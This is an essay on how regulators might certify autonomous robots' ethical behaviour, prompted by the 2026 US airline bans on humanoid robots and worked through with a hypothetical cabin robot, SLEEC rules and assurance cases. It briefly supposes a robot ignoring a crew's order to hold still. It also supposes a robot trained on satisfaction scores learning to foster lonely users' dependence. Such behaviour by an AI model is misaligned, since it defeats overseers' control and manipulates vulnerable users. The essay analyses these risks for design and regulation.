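# Certifying the ethical behaviour of autonomous robots before they enter aircraft and other public places

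## What would be certified, and why aircraft raise the question

An autonomous robot can, at least for a while, operate and make decisions without a person supervising it. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product meets stated requirements. To certify a robot's ethical behaviour, such a body would have to examine whatever keeps the robot's choices within stated ethical limits (for instance, that it leaves alone a person who has refused its help) and confirm that it works. Machine ethics, the field that studies how to build such limits into machines, is about twenty years old, and much of its discussion has been about driverless cars. In 2026 humanoid robots began to occupy seats on scheduled passenger flights in the United States, and the airlines had to decide what to do about them.

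### Two robots and four bans

On 30 April 2026 an employee of Elite Event Robotics, a Dallas company that rents out robots for events, took a 75-pound humanoid called Bebop onto Southwest Airlines flight 1568 from Oakland to San Diego. The robot and its case together exceeded the airline's 100-pound limit for carry-on baggage, according to Fox News' *Airline flight delayed for bizarre reason as humanoid robot triggers safety query*, so the employee got Bebop a separate seat, registered for an inanimate object. View from the Wing reported that the crew objected to the robot sitting on the aisle, and it was moved to the window. The crew then asked about the battery, which was over the size limit. The employee removed it, and the flight left about an hour late. Bebop had flown from Dallas to Oakland earlier without difficulty, so the outcome may have depended on which crew asked.

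Aaron Mehdizadeh, who owns another Dallas rental business, fitted his 3.5-foot humanoid, Stewie, with a smaller battery for a flight from Las Vegas to Dallas on 11 May. He says in Frommer's *Southwest Airlines Bans Robots from Flights Following 'Stewie' Incident* (2026) that the battery held 94 watt-hours. Stewie walked through the terminal, boarded and sat by the window without incident. Two days later, Southwest issued a companywide safety alert barring human-like and animal-like robots, according to Audacy's *Southwest Airlines bans human-like robots after Dallas passenger's flight*. A Southwest spokeswoman denied that any single incident prompted the rule, in CultureMap Dallas' *American and Southwest airlines ban humanoid robots as passengers*, though the timing suggests that Stewie's flight may have contributed.

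Delta Air Lines followed on 18 June, United Airlines on 23 July and American Airlines on 17 August. All four bans cover both the cabin and checked baggage, and all four depend on whether a machine resembles a human. Southwest Airlines' *Can I bring a robot onboard?* defines a human-like robot as one designed to resemble or imitate a human "in its appearance, movement, or behavior", and the ban applies "regardless of size or purpose". American Airlines' *Restricted items* uses the same definition and still included the ban in early December 2026. United's definition, as View from the Wing reported it, covers any machine, whether AI-driven or remotely controlled, that mimics how a person looks, moves, thinks or speaks. Delta calls its ban temporary and exempts toys that meet the ordinary limits on carry-on bags and batteries.

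Batteries were the main reason the airlines gave. In CBS News's *Airlines are banning humanoid robots from flights. Why?*, a United spokesperson said that lifelike robots often use types of battery already barred from the airline's flights, and that the policy was "proactive" and not a response to any particular incident. In an internal memo, American also cited large lithium-ion batteries and said it knew of no incident involving such a robot on its own aircraft.

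Most full-size robots have batteries too large to be allowed on passenger aircraft. Lithium-ion cells can overheat without warning and catch fire, so the rules limit the energy a passenger's device may hold, measured in watt-hours (the battery's voltage multiplied by its capacity in ampere-hours). Under US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, passengers may carry a battery of up to 100 watt-hours without permission but need the airline's approval for one of 101 to 160. Larger batteries are banned from passenger aircraft, except in some mobility aids. View from the Wing calculated that the battery in the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, holds about 421 watt-hours (46.8 volts times 9 ampere-hours), more than two and a half times the upper limit. The current humanoid from Figure holds 2.3 kilowatt-hours, over fourteen times the limit, and its battery is part of the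 torso's structure, so a handler could not easily remove it at the gate.

But the bans also cover robots that meet the battery rules. Southwest barred Stewie even though its 94 watt-hour battery was within the limit. View from the Wing pointed out that United now prohibits a human-shaped shell with no battery but still allows a box-shaped machine with a permissible one. Handling risks partly explain these wider bans, since a 75-pound machine can become a projectile, its motors can start by accident, and it can block an aisle or an exit.

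As far as the published rules and press accounts show, nobody checked the software that decides what these robots do. In *Meet Bebop* (Dorsey, 2026), Bebop's handler recalls that the crew asked what kind of battery the robot had and wanted to see it. One officer at the security checkpoint gave Mehdizadeh trouble over Stewie until a supervisor resolved the matter. American has told staff who discover a robot after check-in to follow the FAA procedure for undeclared dangerous goods, which also covers unlabelled explosives and compressed gases. None of the four airlines has described a way for a manufacturer to submit a robot's controller for inspection, or offered to carry a robot that had passed one. The words "behavior" and "thinks" appear in the definitions only to describe how a robot resembles a person, not to set a standard of conduct.

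The consumer advocate Christopher Elliott, in *Should airlines ban robots?* (2026), objected to this feature. He wrote that cognition has nothing to do with watt-hours and that no reported incident involved a robot doing anything a suitcase could not do. He wanted airlines to test the hazard and then write a rule about the battery alone. Such a rule would be adequate for robots that travel as luggage but would not help with a robot that works during the flight, because battery size has no bearing on whom the robot will touch or whose orders it will follow.

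Robots of that kind may well arrive with passengers who need them. Delta Air Lines states in *Automotive, Household & Personal Electronic Items* that human-like and animal-like robots "are not considered assistive devices". Federal law defines an assistive device by its function, as equipment that helps a passenger with a disability to hear, see, communicate, manoeuvre or manage other functions of daily life. Both Elliott and View from the Wing expect a machine that guides a blind traveller to qualify, whatever it looks like. Elliott also noted that neither the FAA nor the Department of Transportation had restricted robots. Private carriers imposed the bans, and which public authority could approve a robot for cabin work is a separate legal question.

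### Robots already at work around aircraft

While American carriers were turning humanoid robots away, Japan Airlines began testing them at Tokyo's Haneda Airport in May 2026, in a trial that will run for about three years. According to Jiji Press' *JAL to Test Humanoid Robots for Airport Ground Handling Work* (2026), two Chinese-made robots move cargo containers and work the levers that secure them, and autonomous operation is planned for later. The airline chose the human shape because airports and aircraft already fit human bodies, and it lists cabin cleaning among the future tasks. According to Japan Airlines' *Japan's First Demonstration Experiment for Utilizing Humanoid Robots at Airports Begins* (2026), the partner company GMO AI & Robotics supplies the robots and writes their motion programs, and the airline's own ground-handling subsidiary evaluates whether they comply with safety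 standards. That is sensible for a trial, but the operator is assessing its own equipment, which is different from certification by an authorised body.

Japan Airlines also runs driverless tractors that tow cargo containers, at Haneda and Narita since December 2025 and at Fukuoka since October 2026. The tractors make real decisions, but on restricted ground away from the public. TravelWires' *JAL introduces driverless cargo towing at Fukuoka Airport* describes a route of about 1.7 kilometres at Fukuoka and operating rules that the airline and the airport company drew up together.

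The only robot known to have worked in an aircraft cabin during a flight was surrounded by passengers but had almost nothing to decide. In November 2025 the Russian low-cost carrier Pobeda put a Unitree G1 named Volodya on a flight between Moscow and Ulyanovsk. It greeted passengers, walked the aisle and took a seat for take-off and landing. Van der Hoeven reported in *Pobeda Tests Unitree Humanoid Robot as Cabin Crew* that its gestures in the safety demonstration were pre-programmed and that the human crew kept every safety and service task. According to Russian Life's *Volodya the Robot's New Job* (2025), Volodya was equipped with a Russian-built AI model, and Pobeda said it was prepared to use robots once society and the law were ready.

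The tractors are autonomous but work away from the public, while Volodya worked among the public with very little autonomy. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, a position paper by philosophers and engineers, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) similarly observed that the machines of the previous fifty years of automation either worked in a segregated space or had no means of doing damage. They expected driverless cars to break both restrictions. A robot that helped passengers in an aircraft cabin would also break them, in a more difficult setting.

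A passenger in a window seat during a flight cannot walk away from a robot they dislike, as they could in a terminal, and no technician can come aboard if it misbehaves. The passengers are strangers to one another. Some are asleep, very young or frail, or share no language with the crew, and the aisle is so narrow that anything moving along it brushes against people's shoulders. Passengers have to follow some instructions from the crew, so a robot must be able to tell a flight attendant's order from a passenger's, even when the passenger owns the robot. An evacuation also changes within seconds what counts as acceptable, because taking someone by the arm may help them get out alive when it would have been intrusive a minute earlier, and a robot that stands politely in the aisle is now blocking the way out.

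### The cabin robot

The cabin robot is a hypothetical mobile robot that helps passengers get to their seats, the lavatory or an exit in an aircraft cabin. It has three actions: guiding a passenger by touch, with a light hold on the arm; guiding by voice; and holding still. Its imaginary maker has written a first draft of three rules.

1. Do not touch a passenger who has not agreed.
2. Hold still when the crew order it.
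3. In an evacuation, guide by touch any passenger who blocks the aisle.

Each rule looks reasonable alone, but it is easy to imagine a passenger for whom they conflict. Whoever turns the draft into proper requirements will need to address such conflicts.

These are rules of ethical behaviour, which differs from physical safety. If the robot's battery catches fire during boarding, that is a failure of physical safety alone, because the robot has made no choice. If the robot takes the arm of a passenger who has just said no and gently leads her to the right seat, it has done wrong even if every physical measurement is within limits. Some failures are both. If the crew order the robot to hold still because of turbulence and it carries on down the aisle, it has disregarded the people with the authority to stop it, and it is also a heavy object moving loose among seated passengers. The airlines'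 bans address the fire risk, and they also prevent the other failures by keeping the robot off the aircraft. An authority that wanted to let the robot on board would also need evidence about how it responds to passengers' refusals and the crew's orders.

### Three forms of ethical control

Ethical control means any part of a robot meant to keep its choices within stated ethical limits. It can take the form of written rules, a separate checking component or trained behaviour. Engineers can combine these forms, but how an outsider could check them differs considerably from one form to another.

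Written rules are part of the controller, the software that selects the robot's next action. Charisi and colleagues describe one such design, in which the decision-making program holds a ranking of principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". Other components label each available action with the principles it would violate, and the program picks the least unethical action under the ranking. If the cabin robot worked this way, its makers would have to rank a passenger's refusal against a passenger's safety, and an inspector could read the ranking. The system can be verified in advance because the makers fix the principles before the robot goes into service and do not change them afterwards. The drawback is that a programmer must give each broad principle one clear interpretation and turn continuous camera and microphone signals into plain statements such as "this passenger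 has agreed".

An ethical governor is a separate component that checks each action the robot proposes and blocks or replaces those that break its rules. In the cabin robot, the controller might propose to guide the passenger in row 14 by touch; the governor would check whether that passenger had agreed, find no record of it, and substitute guidance by voice. Charisi and colleagues class the governor with written rules because it contains rules. The separation is important for certification because an inspector can examine a small governor even when the controller is too large or obscure to read. Some doubts about the rest of the robot remain, because a governor that receives a false report of who has agreed will approve touching a passenger who has not.

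Trained behaviour comes from examples or from rewards. Charisi and colleagues cite a system by Anderson and Anderson, published in 2014, that learned from cases of ethical dilemma. Each case paired a more ethical action with a less ethical one and scored both in whole numbers on features such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy. A score was positive if the feature was present and negative if it was absent. Leading an unwilling passenger by the arm might score plus one for benefit and minus two for autonomy. The program derived a general principle for preferring one action to another from these cases. In 2016, Abel and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, rewarding their agent for the right decision and penalising it for the wrong one.

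The Andersons' program produced a principle that a person could read, but most trained robots do not. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from written rules, and in current systems what it has learned is spread over a very large number of numerical weights. The cabin robot might have learned from thousands of recorded boardings to keep its hands off people who pull away. Even if it did so very reliably, its maker could not point to a line of code that contains rule 1.

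### What an inspector would check

People usually have their own reasons for behaving decently. Charisi and colleagues argue that a robot's reasons come instead from its designers, its users and the regulators who keep order in a society. All of these groups need reassurance, so the robot must behave ethically and they must be able to verify that it does.

Verification means showing that a system meets its written requirements, and validation means showing that those requirements are the ones people need. A product can pass one and fail the other. Suppose the maker of the cabin robot defines agreement as pressing "yes" on the seat-back screen, and the robot never touches a passenger who has not pressed it. The robot passes verification. Then a blind passenger who cannot find the button gets no guiding hand, although she is asking for one aloud, while a toddler who has pressed everything on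 the screen is treated as having agreed. The software works as specified, but the requirement is wrong. In the opposite case, the definition of agreement is good, but a programming error makes the robot treat silence as a yes. An engineer can find that error by comparing the robot with its specification, but somebody has to talk to passengers and crew to find the problem with the screen.

An inspector can gather evidence for verification in two ways. White-box inspection is examination with access to code, model weights, design documents or internal records. For the cabin robot's governor, the inspector would read the part that compares a proposed touch with the record of agreement, and look for any way a touch could bypass that check. Black-box testing uses only what goes into the robot and what it does. The inspector would hire people to board a mock-up cabin, have some of them decline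 help in words, some by gesture and some by saying nothing, and count how often the robot reached for an arm anyway. The maker would only have to lend a robot, and the test would cover the whole machine, including its sensors and motors, rather than the governor alone. It would not show what the robot would do in situations that were not staged.

How useful either method is depends heavily on the form of ethical control. An inspector with access to the code can read the rule itself if the robot uses written rules or a governor, but with a learned controller the inspector sees the weights and still has to work out what the robot will do when a passenger says no.

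## Writing ethical expectations as requirements that can be checked

A regulator needs statements that are either true or false of a given robot, such as "when a passenger says no, the robot lets go of her arm within one second". Two inspectors could watch the same robot and disagree about whether it had obeyed a vaguer instruction such as "behave ethically".

Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, counted ten sets of principles for robots and AI published by December 2017, seven of them that year. The sets had much in common: do no harm, respect rights and dignity, be transparent, and keep responsibility with people. But the two researchers found little evidence of accompanying good practice. In their account, principles lead to standards, and standards lead to regulation, which can require certification.

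Principles work fairly well for people because common sense fills the gaps, but a robot has no common sense unless somebody supplies it. Charisi and colleagues illustrate this with a problem called Cake or Death, in which a machine is uncertain whether it is ethical to kill people or to bake them a cake. The answer is obvious to people, but an engineer still has to write it down, along with every other obvious judgement the robot will need.

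### Starting from harms: BS 8611

BS 8611 is a British guide to the ethical design of robots, first published in April 2016. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who helped to draft it, believes it was the world's first standard on robot ethics. The guide extends the risk assessment that safety engineers already practise. *RoboTED* (Winfield, 2020) gives its main definitions. An ethical harm is anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being, and an ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm. An ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

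The assessors list the hazards, judge the level of each risk, choose a mitigation (a change that removes or reduces the risk) and verify that it works. The 2016 edition listed 20 ethical hazards and risks to start from. According to BSI (2023), the British standards body, the current edition treats ethical hazards as broader than physical ones and revises the guidance to help users identify ethical risks.

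Winfield and a colleague tried the method on an imaginary teddy bear that belongs to a child, has cameras for eyes and talks using a chatbot. As a result of their assessment, they added a function that makes the bear say it needs to sleep, and rejected some other functions as too risky. Winfield warns that the process is subjective and will not expose every risk. It succeeds only if the assessors are imaginative about what could go wrong.

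An assessment of the cabin robot might begin with the entries below. The last column contains each mitigation rewritten as a statement that an inspector could judge true or false.

| Ethical hazard | Possible harm | Mitigation | Checkable statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot takes the arm of a passenger who has refused help | Fear, humiliation | Ask before touching | The robot touches no passenger without a recorded agreement |
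| A drowsy passenger mistakes the robot's voice for a flight attendant's | She obeys an order that no crew member gave | Make the voice recognisable | Every spoken message begins with the words "cabin robot" |
| The robot helps only those who speak its language | Unfair treatment | Add languages and pictures | The robot offers help in every language on the airline's list for the route |
| Cameras record passengers asleep | Loss of privacy | Delete the images | No image of a passenger remains in the robot an hour after landing |

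The statements in the last column are narrower than the worries that prompted them. For example, a robot could begin every message with "cabin robot" and still sound so commanding that passengers obey it. The assessors have to judge whether the narrower statement is good enough, because BS 8611 cannot settle that question. BS 8611 is also guidance, so a regulator who wanted to refuse approval would need a legally binding rule.

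### Starting from values: IEEE 7000

The IEEE, a professional body for engineers that also writes technical standards, published IEEE 7000 in 2021. Unlike BS 8611, which starts from what could hurt people, it describes a design process that starts from what they value. The design team first describes how and where people will use the system and whom it will affect, including those who never chose to use it. The team then asks representatives of these groups which values the system could support or damage. Its questions draw on different ethical theories and cover the benefits and harms of wide use, the system's effect on people's character, and the duties it would fulfil or breach.

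Next, the team ranks the values and writes what the standard calls ethical value requirements, then converts these into technical requirements. Suppose passengers consulted about the cabin robot put dignity first. The value requirement might be that each passenger decides whether anything touches her. The technical requirement might be that the robot asks before touching a passenger, waits for a spoken or gestured yes, and treats silence as no. The team records each step so that an inspector can trace the rule about silence back to the passengers who put dignity first.

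*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) records a similar chain for a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. The principle is autonomy, and its proxy, a measurable substitute for something that can't be measured directly, is consent. The resulting requirement is that the system must not monitor any vital sign the patient has not authorised. A computer can check that condition for every sensor, which it could not do for "respect autonomy".

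IEEE 7000 governs only the design process. A maker could consult widely, rank the values carefully, keep excellent records and still produce a bad rule. A certificate of compliance would therefore be evidence of how the maker worked, and a regulator would still have to examine what the robot does.

### Rules with "unless" clauses

Ethicists, lawyers and computer scientists have developed a notation for the last step, turning a value into a rule that a computer can analyse. The rules are called SLEEC rules because they cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that they control how a robot responds to particular situations without changing its overall objectives.

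Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, divide the work into five stages. Developers list what the robot can sense and do, draw up rules with the people concerned, check the rules for logical faults, build them into the robot, and verify that the robot obeys them. Their example is a mobile robot with an arm that supports a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. One of its rules reads:

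`when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater`

The rule has a trigger (meal time arrives), a response with a deadline, and an exception with its own response. Every term has to correspond to something the robot can detect or do. If the robot cannot tell whether the user is occupied, the developers must add a way to detect this or change the rule. Calinescu and colleagues accept that a project may fail at this point, and consider cancellation a good outcome if the alternative is a robot that violates people's norms.

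The "unless" clauses let the rules resemble the way people talk about obligations, which nearly always have exceptions, but they also make mistakes easy. The home-care robot had to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another rule required it to call within four minutes of finding the user on the floor, unless she did not assent, in which case it must not call for four minutes. Each rule is sensible alone, but the two can conflict. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The robot must then call within two minutes, but the second rule forbids it from calling for another three.

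Calinescu and colleagues found this conflict with a model checker, a program that examines every reachable state of a model. They resolved it by shortening the ban to one minute, which always leaves time to call about the smoke. A second program revealed a worse problem. Because an unconscious user cannot assent, the rules forbade the robot to call for help when she needed it most. They fixed this by applying the ban only if the user is responsive, so the robot now has to be able to ask whether she is all right and recognise whether she answers.

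### How software finds the faults

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents the second program, LEGOS-SLEEC. The paper defines each kind of fault using traces. A trace is a possible history, written as a list of events and facts, each with its time. *L(R)* is the set of all traces that obey every rule in a rule set *R*.

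- A rule is in **vacuous conflict** if its trigger occurs in no trace in *L(R)*. Whenever the trigger happens, some rule gets broken.
- A rule is in **situational conflict** if some lawful history leads to a point where the rule applies and no continuation can obey all the rules.
- A rule is **redundant** if removing it leaves *L(R)* unchanged.
- The rules are **over-restrictive** if no trace in *L(R)* contains some behaviour that people want: *L(R)* ∩ *L(wanted)* = ∅.
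- The rules are **insufficient** if some trace in *L(R)* contains a behaviour that people want to prevent: *L(R)* ∩ *L(unwanted)* ≠ ∅.

Most of these definitions depend on whether a certain set of traces is empty. The program translates the rules into formal logic and passes them to a solver, which searches for a trace that satisfies them all. Feng and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps people to dress. One rule requires it to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and another forbids it to open them within 40 minutes. The solver proves that no trace containing a request can satisfy both. The program then uses the proof to highlight the clauses responsible, in the stakeholders' original notation.

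Feng and colleagues tried this on nine systems, including a care robot, a tree-disease drone, a hospital triage system and a self-driving car that gives way to emergency vehicles. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules in small teams, between 15 and 39 for each system. Although the teams reviewed, discussed and agreed on their rules by hand, the analysis still found 62 faults, about one for every four rules.

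That is good evidence that careful people miss faults in rules of this kind, but weaker evidence about how the method would work for a regulator. All eight stakeholders were co-authors of the study, and only one of the nine systems was in use at the time. The method also does not cover one class of situational conflict, in which no single response is blocked outright, so rules can pass the check and still conflict.

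Non-specialists may also struggle to read what such programs produce, so *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a language model to explain each conflict in ordinary words. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes a different logic, in which a statement can be partly true. This might suit an unclear response such as a passenger's half-nod, but an inspector would then also have to judge how much of a nod is enough.

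A solver cannot determine whether a consistent set of rules is good. A set containing only the rule "Take every passenger by the arm" is consistent, for example. For this reason, *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which gave SLEEC rules a form that standard solvers can process, concludes that the system as a whole still needs a comprehensive ethical review.

### Repairing the cabin robot's rules

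The cabin robot's three draft rules are few enough to check by hand. They depend on four yes/no facts: whether the crew have ordered an evacuation, whether a passenger is blocking the aisle, whether that passenger agrees to be touched, and whether the crew have ordered the robot to hold still. These give 2⁴ = 16 states, and in each state the robot can guide by touch, guide by voice or hold still.

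In twelve of the states, either there is no evacuation or nobody is blocking the aisle, so rule 3 requires nothing and a robot can satisfy rules 1 and 2 by holding still. The other four states have both an evacuation and a blocked aisle, so rule 3 requires touch.

| Passenger agrees? | Crew order to hold? | Draft rules | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Guide by touch; all three rules met | Guide by touch |
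| No | No | Rule 1 forbids the touch that rule 3 demands | Guide by voice |
| Yes | Yes | Rule 2 demands holding still, rule 3 demands touch | Hold still |
| No | Yes | Rules 1 and 2 both contradict rule 3 | Hold still |

The draft rules therefore cannot all be met in 3 of the 16 states. These are situational conflicts, since rule 3 causes no conflict when the passenger agrees and the crew have given no order. A maker who tested the robot only with cooperative volunteers would miss them.

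The repair leaves rules 1 and 2 alone and rewrites rule 3: *in an evacuation, if a passenger blocks the aisle, hold still if the crew order it; otherwise guide by voice if the passenger has not agreed; otherwise guide by touch.* In SLEEC notation, with the evacuation and the blocked aisle combined in the trigger, it becomes:

`when AisleBlocked and evacuationOrdered then GuideByTouch`
`unless (not passengerAgrees) then GuideByVoice`
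`unless crewOrderHold then HoldStill`

The order of the exceptions matters because when several apply at once, the last in the list (the outermost) takes precedence. If the maker swapped the last two lines, the robot would talk to a reluctant passenger after the crew had told it to hold still, which would break rule 2 again.

Each of the 16 states now has an action that satisfies every rule. Showing that the robot's controller chooses that action requires a separate proof.

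The arithmetic shows where the draft fails but not which rule should give way. The repair puts the crew first, presumably because they may know that the exit ahead is on fire. It also puts a passenger's refusal ahead of the people queuing behind her, which is much more debatable. A cabin safety officer might well argue that lightly holding her arm is a small wrong compared with leaving the aisle blocked in a burning aircraft. But the robot may have misjudged who is blocking whom, and a frightened passenger may struggle when a machine seizes her and block the aisle for longer. Evacuation trials could settle some of this, but the rest is a choice about values that somebody with authority has to make.

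The four facts also leave out whether the passenger can hear, so a deaf passenger who has not agreed gets guidance by voice, which does not help her. The maker could add this as a fifth fact, which would double the number of states to 32. The 16 states also leave out time. If the crew order the robot to hold still while it has someone by the arm, the rule should specify how soon it must let go.

### A regulator's own list: China's proposed standard

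On 2 December 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. According to N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026), the ministry is asking for comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to begin drafting. Drafting would take up to 18 months. The participants include a state electronics standards institute, Peking University and the robot manufacturers UBTech, AgiBot and Unitree, whose G1 flew with Pobeda.

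The proposal is one of nine for humanoid robots. The other eight cover topics such as mechanical safety, chargers, cryptography and data recording, according to *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026). A broader plan aims for at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, as 周 (2026) reported in August in *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意*.

*我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the fullest list of the proposed requirements. An inspector could check some of them directly. A robot would have to indicate that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on, provide a one-touch switch that turns off its emotional mode, and carry a unique identifier that nobody can alter. The inspector could watch the robot, press the switch and read the identifier, but testing whether the identifier can be altered would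 take a determined attempt to alter it. With access to the robot's storage, the inspector could also confirm that it encrypts biometric data and erases everything when its owner scraps it.

Even these items need exact wording. Press reports give three different versions of the requirement that a robot disclose its identity. Xinhua reported that the robot must do so continuously. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) describes disclosure when the robot is switched on, while Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) describes an announcement at each start and periodic reminders afterwards. Under the second version, if the crew switched on the cabin robot before boarding, passengers would miss the disclosure.

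The requirement that users actively confirm intimate physical contact beforehand is close to the cabin robot's rule 1. An inspector could check it once the drafters had defined "intimate" and "confirm". Automatic safeguards in private settings are harder to check, because the robot first has to recognise that a setting is private.

The ban on inducing emotional dependence is the most difficult item to check. Dependence develops in the user over weeks or months, and differs from one user to the next. Somebody who talks to a robot every evening may be dependent on it, or may just enjoy the conversation. To show that the robot caused the dependence, a researcher would have to follow many users for a long time and compare them with similar people who had no such robot. A maker could hardly wait for the results before each sale. The proposed limit on "excessive" companionship has the same problem,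 and "excessive" would also need to be defined.

Guidelines that China's science ministry issued two days earlier suggest a partial solution to this problem. According to Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation*, developers must not set longer use or stronger emotional attachment as an optimisation objective. An inspector could check this in the training records without observing any users. The check is an imperfect proxy, though, because a robot trained only to obtain high satisfaction scores might still learn that lonely customers give the best scores when it encourages them to stay. The guidelines also require developers to give users a way to end the relationship, which is easier to test. They apply to research and development and are not a mandatory product standard.

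Both documents account for changes to a robot after approval. The proposed standard would cover a robot from development to recycling. The guidelines call for a new risk assessment when a robot gets a major update or a new function, or is used in a new setting, according to IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*.

### Whose ethics?

One objection to certifying ethical behaviour is that people disagree about what is right, so any certified rule set imposes some people's ethics on everybody else. The best-known evidence of this disagreement is *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), which collected about 40 million online decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. Most respondents preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of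 these preferences varied between three broad groups of countries. For instance, the preference for the young was much weaker in a group that included many East Asian countries.

Research on personal space is more relevant to the cabin robot. Sorokowska and colleagues (2017), in *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, asked nearly 9,000 people in 42 countries how close a stranger should stand. Country averages ranged from about 75 centimetres in Argentina to about 140 in Romania. An aircraft aisle is narrower than either, so a robot moving along it will be too close for almost everyone, and much too close for some.

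Disagreement also arises within a single project. Calinescu and colleagues list several open problems with their method: stakeholders interpret the same value differently, privacy can conflict with transparency and safety with autonomy, and there is no agreed test for when a rule set is complete enough.

I think the objection is right that no rule set will be neutral, but it is weaker than it seems. In the Moral Machine, self-selected internet users had to choose between deaths. Most of what a cabin robot does is far less contentious, and few cultures would approve of a machine that grabs people who have said no. People differ over how much contact is welcome, but a rule can depend on each person's answer, as rule 1 does, rather than on nationality. A smaller set of real conflicts remains, such as when one person's refusal delays other people's escape. Legislatures and regulators already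 settle such questions without waiting for everyone to agree, as Germany has done by statute for one dilemma in self-driving cars.

If a maker states no policy on refusals, its robot will still respond in some way when a passenger refuses. That response is in effect a policy, but one that is harder to find and argue with than a public rule.

### Whether a machine can have ethics

Other critics accept that the rules matter but hold that they apply to people rather than robots. In 2010 a group of British researchers drafted five principles of robotics for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funding body. The principles treat humans as the responsible agents and robots as tools and products. Designers should make robots safe and secure, should not use a deceptive appearance to exploit vulnerable users, and should make it possible to find out who is legally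 responsible for any robot. China's proposed identity notice and identifier serve much the same purposes. The 2016 edition of BS 8611 is also consistent with this view. According to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*, it defined ethics as a common understanding of principles that "constrain and guide human behaviour".

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2019), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, examined the usual arguments for giving robots moral reasoning and found none convincing. These arguments were that it would prevent harm, earn public trust, stop people from misusing robots, improve on human judgement and teach us about morality. They argued, for example, that preventing harm is a matter of safety, and that a machine can be safe without moral reasoning. They concluded that nobody should develop such robots for sale until advocates give better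 reasons.

Winfield, who helped write the EPSRC principles and built experimental ethical robots, came to share some of these doubts. In 2018 he wrote that explicit ethical rules might make robots less safe, because a manufacturer, user or hacker could alter the rules to make a robot behave badly.

Much of this criticism is compatible with certification. "The robot touches no passenger without a recorded agreement" is a requirement on a product, like a limit on battery size, and nobody has to believe that the robot understands consent. The maker and the airline remain responsible for meeting it. In the repaired rule 3, people made the moral choice beforehand, and the robot only detects which of 16 states it is in. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reasonably reply that this is safety engineering under a grander name. The name matters less than whether somebody checks the robot's behaviour,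 and the airlines' battery rules include no such check.

The criticism is stronger in two cases. A certificate that called a robot "ethical" could mislead passengers into trusting its judgement in situations nobody had considered, so it would be better to name the specific rules. And with a learned controller, no person may ever have decided what should happen to the reluctant passenger in the aisle. It is then much harder to argue that the ethics belongs to the designers, who may not know what the robot will do.

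The critics also raise the option of keeping the robot out of the dilemma, which designers tend to neglect. The airline could require the crew to stow the cabin robot before any evacuation. This would eliminate Rule 3 and all three conflicts, but the robot would not help anyone get out.

### Recording the decision in an assurance case

A regulator who approves the repaired rule 3 will want a record of why the maker chose it, particularly if the rule later fails. Safety engineers record such reasons in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. It divides one overall claim into smaller claims until a test result, an analysis or a document can support each one. It also states its assumptions so that critics can challenge them.

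*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to ethics. Its template is organised around four principles: benefit, avoidance of harm, respect for human autonomy, and justice, which concerns whether the benefits and burdens are shared fairly among the people affected. The paper applies the template to an imaginary robot taxi service in a city centre.

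For the cabin robot, the overall claim might be that its conduct towards a passenger who blocks the aisle in an evacuation is ethically acceptable on a single-aisle aircraft with a full crew. The claim about benefit would rest on timed evacuation trials with and without the robot. The claim about autonomy would rest on the 16-state table, which shows that the rules never require the robot to touch someone who has not agreed. The claim about justice would be hard to support, because the deaf passenger gets less help than everyone else. The maker would have to change the rule, add a visual signal or explain why the difference is tolerable.

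Silva Junior and colleagues also want developers to record each decision and the reason for it. They distinguish non-negotiable constraints, such as safety and certification requirements, from values such as privacy and autonomy, which can be traded off depending on the situation. That distinction would be useful in the cabin, where the crew's authority to stop the robot probably belongs in the first group and the wording of its greeting in the second.

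The record should include rejected arguments. If the cabin safety officer wanted the robot to be allowed to touch passengers who refused, the record should state her reasons and the evidence that would prove her right, such as trials in which voice guidance failed to clear the aisle. An investigator could then tell whether a bad outcome came from a risk the maker had knowingly accepted or one nobody had noticed.

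Makers usually write their own assurance cases and want them accepted. A well-organised argument can rest on weak evidence, and a claim such as "passengers were consulted" may mean that the company asked six of its own employees. Before accepting a case, a regulator could ask a separate team, including people with disabilities and experienced cabin crew, to try to find flaws in it.

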